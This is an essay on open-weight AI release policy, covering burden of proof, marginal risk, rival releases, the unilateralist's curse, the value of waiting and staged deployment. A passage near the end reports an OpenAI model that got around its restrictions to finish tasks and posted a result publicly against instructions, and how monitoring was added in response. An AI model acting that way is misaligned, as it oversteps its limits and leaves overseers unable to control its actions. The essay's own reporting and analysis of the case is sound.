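The opposing view is that people should be free to build and publish things unless somebody has a good reason to stop them. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, applies this view to open models. It argues that governments should permit powerful ones by default and restrict them only when they pose an unacceptable risk that no less burdensome measure can reduce. Under its proposal, anyone who wants a restriction must show how likely and how bad the harm is, and how confident they are in those estimates. It argues that most arguments for keeping models closed are too speculative to meet this standard.

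The commentary compares open models with speech, groceries, electricity and the web, which it says we wouldn't restrict without compelling evidence of harm. The comparison with speech is reasonable, but the others are weaker. Food producers and electricity companies have to meet many safety rules before they sell anything, and regulators don't wait for each new product to harm someone.

Other opponents of restrictions made similar arguments in 2026. Lambert and Xu (2026), in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, feared that new US rules might ban open-source AI, even by accident. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argued that interruptions like the 18-day loss of two Anthropic models in June push people towards Chinese models, which American officials cannot shut off. The think tank is right to count the interruption as a harm, but the number of people who switched would measure that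 harm better than the number of days.

The industry letter that Microsoft published in July called for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and warned against "premature restrictions". Requiring demonstrated harm works well if the harms are small and frequent, because the first few cases provide evidence without doing much damage. It works badly for a pandemic, because the evidence would come only from the disaster that the rule is supposed to prevent. The letter also sets a much lower standard for benefits, predicting gains for factories, hospitals, farms and classrooms and supporting the prediction mostly with the history of open-source software. If harms have to be real and demonstrated before they count, the same standard should apply to these gains.

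A legal argument also supports the presumption. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether model weights are speech under the US Constitution, but argues that any licensing system for them should include free-speech protections. American courts require a very strong justification from a government that wants to block a publication in advance, partly because officials might use a licensing system to silence people they dislike.

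That is a good reason to put the burden on governments. It applies much less to a developer's decision, because a developer who decides not to publish its own agent isn't censoring anyone. People have a right to publish many things they would be wrong to publish. Much of the case against precaution is about bans, so a developer can accept those arguments and still require strong evidence from itself.

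### Reasons to ask more of those who promise benefits

Supporters of release should meet a higher standard of proof for publishing weights or code, because publication cannot be undone. This reason does not apply to a monitored service, which the team can close. The permanence of harms such as death does not by itself justify a higher standard, because withholding an agent can also cause permanent harm. For example, a patient might die in an attack that the agent would have prevented.

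The people at risk have also not consented to the risk. Selgelid reports that many writers on gain-of-function research object to scientists imposing serious risks on the public without its consent or adequate input. In Selgelid's own framework, a study is harder to justify if its risks fall on people who are unlikely to benefit, or if nobody will compensate those it harms. AI releases often have both problems. A customer of a small firm with old software gains little from the flaw-finding agent and has nobody to sue if a stranger uses it against the firm.

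Requiring everyone's consent is unworkable, because it would let one person block any road, vaccine or computer program. The customer hasn't agreed to live with unrepaired flaws either. But most people think it is worse to harm somebody than to fail to help them, and on that view the developer needs a better justification for releasing a dangerous agent than for keeping it private. Steel argues that this distinction can't justify precautionary regulation, because a government that bans something is also acting and may cause harm. That objection doesn't apply to a developer that keeps its own agent private. The developer may still have a duty to help, especially if it already knows about dangerous flaws, but it can meet much of that duty by reporting them.

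A developer can't ask millions of people for their consent, but it can consult people who represent some of them. It could describe the planned release to hospital security staff, software maintainers and consumer groups, publish their objections, and explain how it responded. It could also buy insurance or set aside money for victims. If the people most exposed to the risk still oppose the release, their opposition should count for more than the enthusiasm of the agent's future users.

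Supporters of release also usually have more information than critics, and they stand to profit. The developer can run the agent a thousand times before anyone outside the company sees it. Critics may have only a demonstration and a press release, so it would be unfair to require them to prove what the agent can do. But hospitals know more than the developer about how slowly they install software fixes, and police know more about how criminals choose their targets. The developer should therefore produce the evidence about its agent, and it can fairly ask critics for evidence about the conditions the agent would be released into.

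A developer's profit motive is a less convincing reason for a higher standard of proof. It makes developers more likely to choose favorable tests and leave out bad results, but a higher threshold doesn't fix a biased test. Outside testers with the right to publish what they find would help much more. If a developer's evidence is good, its profit motive doesn't make the agent any more dangerous.

### Reasons for equal standards

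Withholding can also cause deaths, and those deaths are harder to see. The family of someone poisoned by a new drug may know which drug was responsible, but families of patients who die while regulators delay a good drug may never know that it could have helped. Sunstein suggests that precaution appeals to people partly because they feel losses more strongly than gains they never received. The same bias could affect decisions about agents, since a break-in that used a published agent might make the news, while one that a withheld agent would have prevented looks like any other break-in.

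This is a strong argument for giving both kinds of death equal weight, but it doesn't show that they are equally likely. If the team expects publication to prevent five deaths and cause fifty, treating every life equally would still lead it to keep the agent private.

Critics have interests too. Sunstein gives the example of European farmers who appealed to precaution to keep out American competitors that used genetically modified crops. *Anthropic's lonely island* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic was the only frontier AI lab that declined to sign the industry letter, and that some people accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, denied this and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Even if the accusation were true, it would not show whether a particular model is dangerous.

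People's existing priorities can bias their judgment, as money can. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observed in a guide to the open-model debate that when the effects are uncertain, people tend to lean on the benefits or risks that already matter most to them. Someone who has worked in biosecurity for ten years will easily imagine how a model could help a terrorist, while a longtime developer of open software will more readily think of what volunteers could do with it. Both should have to answer the same questions about where their numbers came from.

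The arguments for equality are convincing about the quality of evidence. An invented probability is equally bad whether it supports a benefit or a harm. But it doesn't follow that a developer should need equal confidence to release and to withhold, because the confidence needed depends on how bad each mistake would be. If releasing a harmful agent would be nine times as bad as withholding a harmless one, the developer should release only if it is more than 90% confident that the agent is harmless, and withhold if the chance of harm is above 10%, even though the same rules of evidence apply to both sides.

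### Who produces the evidence and how strong it must be

Lawyers distinguish between the duty to produce evidence and the standard that evidence must meet. In debates about AI releases, people often treat the two as one. The Wingspread Declaration puts the whole burden on an activity's supporters, while the industry letter implies that those who want restrictions should demonstrate harm. But one side can be required to produce test results without automatically losing if the results are unclear.

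The AI Frontiers commentary would require confident evidence before a government restricts an open model. But it would also accept, if necessary, a rule that frontier developers get outside evaluations before release, share the findings with government institutes and document how they reached their decision. Anthropic takes a harder line on open models, but it too supports mandatory safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*. So people who disagree about how much proof a restriction needs can still agree that the developer should be responsible for testing.

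The law firm adds that a rich company can absorb the cost of testing more easily than a small open-source team. If the rules ignore this, they will mostly protect large companies from competition. A public institute could test the agent for the team, or the team could begin with a cheap test of the most dangerous abilities and pay for more tests only if the results are worrying. But a small team's agent can do as much damage as a large company's, so a team that lacks money should get help with testing rather than be allowed to provide weaker evidence.

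The larger the possible losses, the stronger the evidence required for release should be, which in practice probably means sorting agents and models into a few levels. Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* recommends stricter conditions for more advanced models, and suggests that some weights might in future be available only to verified users. Capability is a reasonable but imperfect guide to the possible loss, since a brilliant model that only translates novels may need less testing than a mediocre one that controls a water plant.

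The evidence will sometimes leave the question open. If the team accepts up to a 10% chance of harm and estimates the chance at 2–5%, it can release the agent whoever has the burden of proof. If the estimate is 5–20%, the burden decides the outcome. In that case, a developer considering an irreversible release should not go ahead, because strangers would bear the risk and the developer is the one who can run more tests. If critics had to prove harm instead, the developer would have a reason not to look for it, since ignorance would be enough to allow the release.

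Critics could abuse this rule by raising a new doubt every time the developer answered the last one. They should have to explain how the harm would happen and what test result would change their minds. If the developer runs that test and the result is reassuring, the critics need a new argument and can't just widen their range of estimates for the harm.

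## Does it matter if someone else would release it anyway?

Some developers accept that a release could do harm but argue that withholding it would prevent little of that harm, because someone else would soon publish something similar. A June 2026 Lawfare column about an "unwinnable battle" made this argument under the heading "Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot". Whether the argument holds for a particular release depends on what criminals can already use, how soon a rival would publish, and how sure anyone can be that the rival would publish at all.

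### Measuring what a release adds

By January 2025 there was broad agreement that people should judge open models by their marginal risk, according to *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, had already divided the analysis into six steps. Applied to the flaw-finding agent, they look like this:

1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the agent, how, and with what resources. A lone criminal who breaks into small firms is a different threat from a government that wants to shut down a power grid.
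2. Estimate the existing risk. Criminals already break into small firms, often with free tools.
3. List the existing defences, such as automatic updates and rewards for people who report flaws.
4. Look for evidence that the agent adds risk beyond what steps 2 and 3 describe.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt, including by using the agent themselves.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how quickly models will improve and how cheap they will become.

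Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to two kinds of misuse and got opposite results. The first was fake sexual images of real people. People had made these with Photoshop for years, and a bot on the messaging app Telegram had produced more than 100,000 of them. But open models let non-experts make images of a particular person on a phone or laptop, users could easily remove the safeguards, and there were already victims. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable.

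For automated flaw-finding, they judged the marginal risk to be low. Attackers had long used similar tools, defenders could use the new ones too, and there was no known case of a malicious user succeeding with an open model. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Two and a half years later, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which can write working exploits, so the analysis needs redoing. The sixth step is useful here because it identifies which assumptions to recheck.

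Kapoor and colleagues also found that six of seven earlier studies of misuse had left out or only partly covered some of the steps. Those studies hadn't shown that open models added to the feared harms, though the harms could still be real. Some of the 25 authors worked for organisations that publish open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, but the result on fake images suggests that the method doesn't simply favour openness.

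The answer depends largely on whether the team compares publication with the world as it is or with offering the same agent as a monitored service. A monitored service can still be unsafe, because people sometimes get past the safeguards and a company can't easily tell whether a request to find flaws comes from an attacker or a maintainer.

### The same test for benefits

The six steps cover only risk. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no way to weigh marginal benefits against marginal risk, and that it leaves out what people lose when a developer doesn't release a model. They describe several benefits of openness but don't assess them with the same steps.

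The steps need few changes to work for benefits. The team would name the people it expects to help and the task they would use the agent for, then find out how well those people manage now and which other tools or services they could use. Fourth, it would look for evidence that the published agent does better than the best of those alternatives. Fifth, it would ask whether somebody could close the gap without publication, for example by paying for maintainers' access to a service or by fixing the service's unnecessary refusals. Finally, it would state its assumptions, such as that maintainers have time to use the agent or that the service will still exist in two years. The assumption about the service matters because, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, companies regularly retire closed models that researchers depend on.

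Both analyses have to use the same baseline. Suppose the yearly results in one group of projects would be as follows (all the numbers are invented):

| What people can use | Flaws repaired | Break-ins |
|---|---|---|
| No AI agent | 100 | 40 |
| An older agent that is already public | 180 | 70 |
| The older agent, plus the new one as a monitored service | 195 | 71 |
| The new agent, published | 200 | 76 |

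It would be misleading for the team to claim that its agent doubles the number of repairs and adds only six break-ins, because the first figure compares it with having no agent and the second compares it with the older agent. Compared with the older agent, publication adds 20 repairs and six break-ins. Compared with the monitored service, it adds five of each. A critic could also mix baselines to make publication look worse, by blaming it for 36 extra break-ins and crediting it with only five repairs.

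If a capability is already available, releasing it usually adds less benefit as well as less harm. Supporters of OpenClaw had this problem when they called it both transformative and a small addition to public models.

The availability of a similar capability elsewhere reduces the benefits and harms of release equally only if attackers and defenders have the same access to it. In the summer of 2026, selected defenders had Mythos Preview and most attackers had nothing like it, so publishing an equivalent model added more to what attackers could do than to what those defenders could do. Publishing adds more for defenders when criminals already pay for a good tool that volunteer maintainers can't afford. A developer who says that a capability is already available should therefore say who can get it and at what price.

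Price matters even if a new model is no more skilled than an old one. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK AI Security Institute published in July 2026, compared the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro with the closed model Claude Opus 4.5. On tasks that both always solved, the open model cost $0.28 per task at list prices and the closed one cost $12.50. With $1,000, someone could run about 3,600 such tasks on the open model and 80 on the closed one. That is a large difference to a criminal who attacks thousands of small targets, and to a maintainer with little money.

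### How soon someone else would release it

AISI estimated that leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The four- and seven-month figures come from different tests. On 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that call for ten years' experience, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI considered the second result weaker evidence because it had fewer such tests.

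Later figures don't show a clear trend. In October, Barry put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber tasks, but used different tests, so this doesn't show that the gap had widened. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in general ability since January 2026. The average gap on its capability index was eight points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

A lag of a few months can also hide a large difference in capability. On ExploitBench, a test of attacks on the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21% and Mythos Preview at 57%. The Decoder reported that neither GLM-5.2 nor another open-weight model, Kimi K3, achieved a full exploit, while leading American models did so in 20 of 41 tasks. The debate about Mythos was therefore not moot in June, when the Lawfare column appeared. It was nearly moot by the end of August, because Z.AI had published a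 model that built exploits about as often as Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests, less than five months after the announcement of Mythos Preview. Open models kept up on this skill, although AISI had warned that it could not predict from its estimate whether they would keep up with such a big jump.

A developer of closed models can use the lag between closed and open models to estimate roughly when an open equivalent will appear, but the lag is much less useful to the leading open developer. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 set the cyber lag in these estimates, and Z.AI published both, so Z.AI can't use the lag to show that somebody else would have released them. It would have to consider how soon the next-best open developer would have matched them. For GLM-5.2 the wait might have been short, since Kimi K3's weights were due about six weeks later. For GLM-5.3 it was at least about seven weeks, since the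 model was still the best open-weight model in Barry's comparison that long after Z.AI published it.

### What an earlier release costs

If a rival is going to publish anyway, the team's release changes when the harm starts more than whether it happens. Suppose that misuse of the published agent would cost $2 billion a year and that a rival would publish an equivalent in six months. The team's release brings the misuse forward by half a year, which costs

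$2 billion × 0.5 = $1 billion

Publishing earlier also brings the benefits sooner. If publication is worth $3 billion a year more than a monitored service, starting six months earlier gains $1.5 billion, and the team should publish. The team should not publish if the difference is $1 billion a year, because the earlier start then gains only $500 million.

In this simple case, the length of the wait doesn't change the decision. If the wait is one month instead of six, the harm is about $167 million and the benefit about $83 million, so publication is still a mistake, though a less expensive one. The prospect of a rival's release reduces both the harm and the benefit, but it doesn't make a harmful release beneficial.

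Releasing a capability only months before someone else would can still do a lot of harm. Greenblatt estimates that publishing weights that help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation. At that rate, publishing them six months early would cause about 50,000. Lambert may be right that an open Mythos Preview would have been more of an acceleration than a sudden jump in danger, but we would still need to know how much harm the acceleration would have done.

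Certainty about the rival matters more than it might seem. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a rival publishes in six months and a 30% chance that nobody does for five years. On average, the team's release then brings misuse forward by

0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 5 = 1.85 years

The expected cost is $3.7 billion. A team that treated the rival's release as certain would underestimate both the harm and the benefits by almost three-quarters.

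The decision can change if defenders use the delay. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for them to prepare, and Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* similarly argues that a closed lead of about six months gives people time to see a danger coming and plan for it. Suppose six months of repairs would cut the later cost of misuse from $2 billion to $1.5 billion a year. Over the next two years, misuse would cost $4 billion if the capability were published immediately, but $2.25 billion if the rival published it after six months ($1.5 billion a year for a year and a half). The early release would then be responsible for $1.75 billion of harm, instead of the original $1 billion, which still applies if defenders would do nothing with the time.

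### When small increases add up

The main objection to judging releases by their marginal risk is that many small increases can produce a large one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes this point, as do Tse and colleagues. If each of ten releases raises the risk by 10%, the total risk is multiplied by

1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6

Each developer could truthfully say that its model was only slightly more dangerous than the last, and scientists could say the same about each new paper on altered viruses.

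This growth in risk isn't always a reason to stop. If benefits also grow by 10% with each release, they too are 2.6 times as large after ten releases, and a series of releases that were each worthwhile can be worthwhile as a whole. The risk may also not keep growing, because ten models that can all do the same thing add little risk after the first. And if defenders cut the risk by 10% after each release, ten releases leave it about 10% lower than it started, since each one multiplies the risk by 1.1 × 0.9, or 0.99.

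The objection is much more convincing when developers treat a small increase in risk as zero, and so never weigh it against anything. The objection also matters if there is a level of risk society shouldn't exceed. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 0.5% and the limit is 1%. After seven releases that each raise the chance by 10%, it is about 0.97%, and the eighth takes it over the limit. The eighth developer has done nothing worse than the first, and might reasonably complain about being the only one told to stop.

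Developers could avoid this by comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the open models of January 2026, as well as with the latest ones. Tse and colleagues recommend periodically reviewing whether the cumulative trend should change the threshold for release. But they also suggest basing the amount of testing on how close a model is to the closed frontier, with only light checks for models well below it. That saves effort now, but as the frontier advances, a model that trails far behind it in 2028 may be more dangerous than anything public in 2026. Distance from the frontier therefore shouldn't be the only criterion.

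No single developer can track the total well. A public institute could estimate it each year and announce how much room remains before the limit. Developers would then have to compete for that room or share it, which would at least encourage them to ask whether a minor release was worth using some of it.

### Ten developers and one mistake

The rival's release may itself be a mistake. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers several people who could each take the same action, all of whom want what is best for everyone. Each independently estimates whether the action would do good, and it happens if any one of them thinks it would. A harmful action therefore becomes more likely as more people are able to take it, even if nobody is selfish or biased.

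Suppose ten developers have each built a similar flaw-finding agent, and publication would be harmful. If each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it good, the chance that at least one publishes is

1 − (1 − 0.1)¹⁰ ≈ 65%

The developer who releases a capability is likely to be the one who made the biggest mistake in judging it, for the same reason that the option with the highest estimated value is usually worse than estimated. Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, reportedly thought they could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits, and any one of them could have done it alone.

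Developers' mistakes aren't fully independent, because developers read the same test results and hire people with similar training. If all ten would make the same judgement, the chance of a harmful release falls back to 10%. The true figure is probably between 10% and the figure for fully independent mistakes, but nobody has measured it for AI releases.

The unilateralist's curse also gives a developer some reason to ask why its rivals haven't already published. If nine rivals have the same agent and have all kept it private, they may have noticed a danger that the developer missed. Their keeping it private is weak evidence of danger if they are reserving the agent for paying customers, but stronger evidence if some of them normally publish their work.

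### Acting less on one's own judgement

Bostrom and colleagues suggest three ways to reduce the problem. One is for developers to share their evidence and reasoning before any of them acts, which might correct a developer who has overlooked something. This can be slow, developers may not know who the others are, and discussing a dangerous capability in detail may spread it. They may also still disagree.

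A developer can also correct for the curse on its own. Before publishing, it imagines that everyone else who could publish has decided not to, and asks how good the release looks in that case. In one version of their model, possible actions are worth zero on average, and the errors in estimates vary as much as the true values. If both typically vary by $50 million, a single developer should publish whenever its estimate is above zero. With two developers, each should publish only if its estimate is above about $27 million, and with four, about $50 million. No real developer could check the assumptions behind these exact thresholds, but it is sensible to become more cautious as the number of rivals who could publish grows.

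The third approach is to let the group decide. Developers could follow existing laws or customs, hold a majority vote, or, if they can't communicate, imagine how such a vote would go. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 agreed on guidelines. In the example of the ten developers, a vote would help a lot if their errors are independent, because the chance that six or more wrongly support publication is about one in 7,000, but it wouldn't help if they all made the same mistake.

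It's hard to decide who should vote. A vote among the ten would be biased towards publication because it would leave out developers who thought flaw-finding agents too dangerous to build. It would also leave out the hospitals and small firms that might suffer. Bostrom and colleagues mention both problems but don't settle them. A developer who intends to publish whatever the result probably shouldn't get a vote, since only the others would be giving up any freedom.

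The same error can block good releases. If all ten reviewers must approve a useful agent, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it harmful, the chance that someone blocks it is again 65%. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where any of five countries can veto most resolutions. A majority vote makes harmful releases much less likely than letting one developer act alone, and makes wrongly blocked releases much less likely than giving everyone a veto. A group that feared a harmful release more than a missed good one could require seven or eight votes out of ten.

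*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, objects that people already face strong pressure to conform, such as loyalty to friends and the punishment of dissenters, so another rule against acting alone would mostly slow progress. Its examples include Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who promoted hand-washing, and Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery. Bostrom and colleagues accept that their principle might not have improved history overall. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most of his colleagues with access presumably would not have. But they suspect that pressure to conform is weaker in modern science, which rewards people for being first.

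The reply is a good argument against applying the principle to every disagreement, and it is fair to ask for arguments about specific harms. It is less persuasive about open weights. Semmelweis's hospital could have stopped the hand-washing if the practice had proved harmful. A developer can't undo the release of a model's weights, so it has more reason to consult others first. If rivals oppose a release, the developer can still argue for it publicly without going ahead alone.

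### Does inevitability excuse the one who goes first?

If the team knows that a rival will publish an equally dangerous agent tomorrow, waiting would prevent almost no harm. People who judge actions only by their consequences would then have little reason to object if the team published today. Many others would still object. Someone who steals an unlocked bicycle has wronged its owner, even if another thief was already walking towards it. On this view, the rival's plans don't reduce the team's responsibility for what it did.

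If a team isn't to blame for break-ins because a rival would have enabled them anyway, it can't take credit for the hospitals' repairs either, except for helping some hospitals make them sooner.

Developers who predict that someone else will release a capability can also make that prediction come true by acting on it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build AI with general human-level abilities. In the model, a disaster hurts the leader and the follower equally, so its size doesn't affect either competitor's decision to lead or follow. A planner who cared about everyone's welfare would take it into account. The competitors who most fear a disaster and trust their rivals least have the strongest incentive to race. The model assumes that the winner takes everything, which fits free software poorly, but the same reasoning can lead ten developers to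 publish only because each expects the others to, even if all ten would prefer that nobody did.

Going first is easier to defend if it replaces something worse. Bostrom and colleagues describe how the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could set off an enormous explosion. He assumed other scientists were doing similar experiments, and at first vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he confided in colleagues because he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb. His disclosure started Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use a bomb offensively.

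Rotblat had a better reason than most developers do, since a bomb that only Germany had would have been far worse than one that both sides had. A developer could make a similar case if releasing its own model, trained without virology, would lead a rival not to publish one trained with it. But if the rival would publish anyway, releasing the safer model prevents nothing. A team that relies on this defence should be able to say who the rival is, what it would publish and when, and why going first would change that. It should also ask the rival to hold back, because if the rival agrees, its release was not inevitable.

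## When is it better to wait or to release in stages?

A developer whose rivals agree to hold back gains time, but that time is useful mainly if somebody learns something from it. Economists have studied this since 1974, when Arrow and Fisher considered, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, whether to develop wild land whose value is still uncertain. Felling an old forest is irreversible, so anyone who does it now gives up the chance to learn first and decide afterwards. The value of that chance is called quasi-option value. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* also credits Claude Henry, who published the idea in the same year.

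### What a delay is worth

Suppose the team with the flaw-finding agent thinks that publishing it is equally likely to gain $100 million or lose $80 million. In millions, publishing now is worth

0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 80 = 10

Waiting three months would cost 10 if the agent is good, because people would go without it, but it would reveal which case holds. The team would then publish only a good agent, so waiting is worth

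0.5 × (100 − 10) + 0.5 × 0 = 45

Waiting is better because the team avoids the loss of 80, and it would still be better if the delay caused a loss of 70 instead of 10.

If the team learns nothing in those three months, it faces the same gamble at the end with a smaller prize. Publishing is then worth 0.5 × 90 − 0.5 × 80 = 5, half of what it was worth at the start. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, defines quasi-option value as the difference between waiting with learning and waiting without it, which is 45 − 5 = 40 here. So nearly all the value of this delay comes from the learning. (A delay can also pay if other people use the time to repair their software, as Anthropic hoped when it gave defenders a head start.)

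Most tests are imperfect. If a test catches a share *s* of harmful agents and never flags a good one, waiting is worth 5 + 40*s*, which exceeds 10 once the test catches more than 12.5% of harmful agents. If the test also wrongly flags 20% of good agents, it has to catch more than 35% of the harmful ones. A fairly poor test can therefore justify a delay when the possible loss is large and permanent.

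Whether the release is permanent matters a lot. Suppose the team could instead run the agent as a monitored service with the same benefits and, if it proved harmful, close it after losing only 5. Starting at once would be worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 5 = 47.5, slightly more than waiting.

Irreversible actions can still be right. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stress that immediate development can be justified if its benefits are large enough. They also warn against adding quasi-option value at the end as a separate benefit. If a calculation already accounts for the team's ability to decide later, this would count the value twice.

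A developer weighing a delay has to count any permanent damage from waiting, such as break-ins that the agent would have prevented. The OECD chapter gives the example of global warming, where a government that waits for better science avoids spending money it can't recover but allows warming it can't reverse. The chapter also cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary values right. That is only one study, but it suggests that considering the value of waiting can't replace estimating benefits and harms.

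### Harms and benefits that appear only in use

The main reply to this argument is that a developer may learn very little while its agent stays private. Fisher and Hanemann accepted that the case for some development is stronger if only development produces the information. For example, an oil company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil under the seabed. But they thought that information about environmental damage usually comes from research that can go ahead without the development.

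The flaw-finding agent involves both kinds of learning. The team can test whether novices can use it to break into practice targets without giving a copy to anyone outside. But the team can't find out in a laboratory whether overworked maintainers will bother to run the agent, or what unexpected jobs people will give it.

OpenAI has made the best-known case for learning from use, which it calls iterative deployment. The company releases a series of gradually more capable systems and uses what it learns from each to make the next one safer. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* bases this approach on the view that dangerous abilities grow steadily, which would make current systems the best available guide to later ones. If those abilities instead arrived in one sudden jump, developers could prepare only by treating weak systems with exaggerated caution. Anthropic made a similar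 argument when it released computer use early.

Some evidence suggests that companies can learn things from a model's use that they miss in research. After about two years of offering language models to outside developers, OpenAI wrote that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a more detailed case. A few people inside the company were using a model designed to work by itself for long periods, and it sometimes got around its restrictions to finish a task. The company's tests had not revealed this. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, trained the model further and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions instead of single actions. When it recreated some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour. OpenAI judged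 everything they missed to be minor, so it restored limited access.

This is good evidence for a small, closely watched first stage, but much weaker evidence for a wide release, since OpenAI learned this from internal use. Even internal use had an effect the company couldn't reverse. The model posted one of its results on a public website against instructions, and although OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, other people had seen it and built on it. In this case the result was a harmless improvement in training a small language model.

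What the team can learn from a stage also depends on how many people are in it and who they are. The team would need about 300,000 users for a 95% chance of seeing a harm that affects one in 100,000. If it admits only vetted security staff, it may learn a lot about accidents and usefulness but very little about what criminals would do.

### Too early to know, too late to change

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. This is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct.

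A developer can switch off a hosted agent within hours, but the people who rely on it may find it harder to go back to working without it. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models a population whose members do a task either with their own skill or with AI, and tend to copy whoever is more successful. Skill improves with practice and fades with reliance on AI. In the model, a temporary advantage for AI, such as a period of low prices, can leave people dependent on it after the advantage has gone.

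The result comes from mathematics and simulations, so it shows how a society could get stuck without showing that any has. But the mechanism is plausible for the flaw-finding agent. If maintainers stop reviewing code themselves for two years, closing the service would leave them worse off than if it had never existed. The team could reduce this risk by keeping the first stage short and asking participating projects to continue some manual review.

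### How fast should adoption be?

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) presents an economic model in which waiting is valuable because society gradually learns whether a new technology will cause a disaster. Sectors can adopt the technology at different times, but if a disaster comes, some that have adopted it can't stop using it. Every year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, so the best policy in the model is to start with the sectors where damage would be smallest and speed up adoption later.

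They illustrated this with a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, does damage worth one to five times a sector's output, and leaves half of the adopting sectors unable to switch back. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the technology raises growth by 0.6 percentage points, and almost 60 years if it raises growth by 1.8 points. The more powerful technology should spread more slowly because it can do more damage, while a short delay gives up only a small part of a very large long-run benefit. When damages are small compared with output, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption.

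A developer can't use the 40 and 60 years to decide how long to hold back an agent, because they depend heavily on how quickly disasters come to light. If that takes 20 years on average, 40 years without a disaster lower the chance of one from 20% to about 3%. If it took one year on average, two years would do the same. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge huge uncertainty about these values.

They also assume that society learns at the same speed however many people use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replaces this with the assumption that people discover harm only through use, and that the chance of discovering it rises in proportion to use. The conclusion changes a great deal. Take the invented agent again, and suppose that full use gains 100 or loses 80 in each of two equal periods:

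| First period | Value if people can stop using it | Value if they can't |
|---|---|---|
| No use | 10 | 10 |
| Full use | 60 | 20 |
| The best scale to start at | 60, at full use | About 26, at five-eighths of full use |

If people can stop using the agent, full use is worth 10 in the first period and 50 in the second, when only a good agent stays in use. Starting would make sense even if the chance of harm were 60%, because the first period would lose 8 on average but the second would gain 40. If people can't stop, it's better to start at partial scale and accept a smaller chance of discovering the harm in time.

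Five-eighths is still a very large start, and it results from assuming that discovery is proportional to use. Fisher and Hanemann pointed out that the right amount of development depends on how quickly extra development stops producing new information. If a twentieth of full use were certain to reveal the harm, starting there would be worth about 48 even when nobody can stop, far more than 26. A developer who argues for a wide release because we will learn from it should therefore be able to explain why we wouldn't learn nearly as much from a small one.

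*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for learning from both use and the passage of time. It recommends an adaptive speed limit, which caps how much a firm may expand the technology in each period. The regulator adjusts the cap as evidence comes in. The firm may know more than the regulator and may care less about harm to others. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, in their model, no other policy gives society a better guarantee in the worst case. The cap works partly because a firm that chooses to go slower than the limit keeps open the option to stop.

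Limiting how quickly access grows suits a hosted service, where a company can admit 1,000 users this month and 5,000 the next. It works poorly for open weights, because publishing them moves from no public access to unlimited copies in one step, though developers can still add stages before publication.

### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages. When it announced the model in February 2019, GPT-2 could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent text, and OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It therefore published only a small version at first, then larger ones over the next nine months, ending with the full model. MindStudio, which sells AI software, describes this as an early example of iterative deployment.

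Between the stages, OpenAI and outside researchers learned that readers often found the model's text credible, that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda, and that software for detecting its output was useful but imperfect. OpenAI published the full model in November, reporting that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

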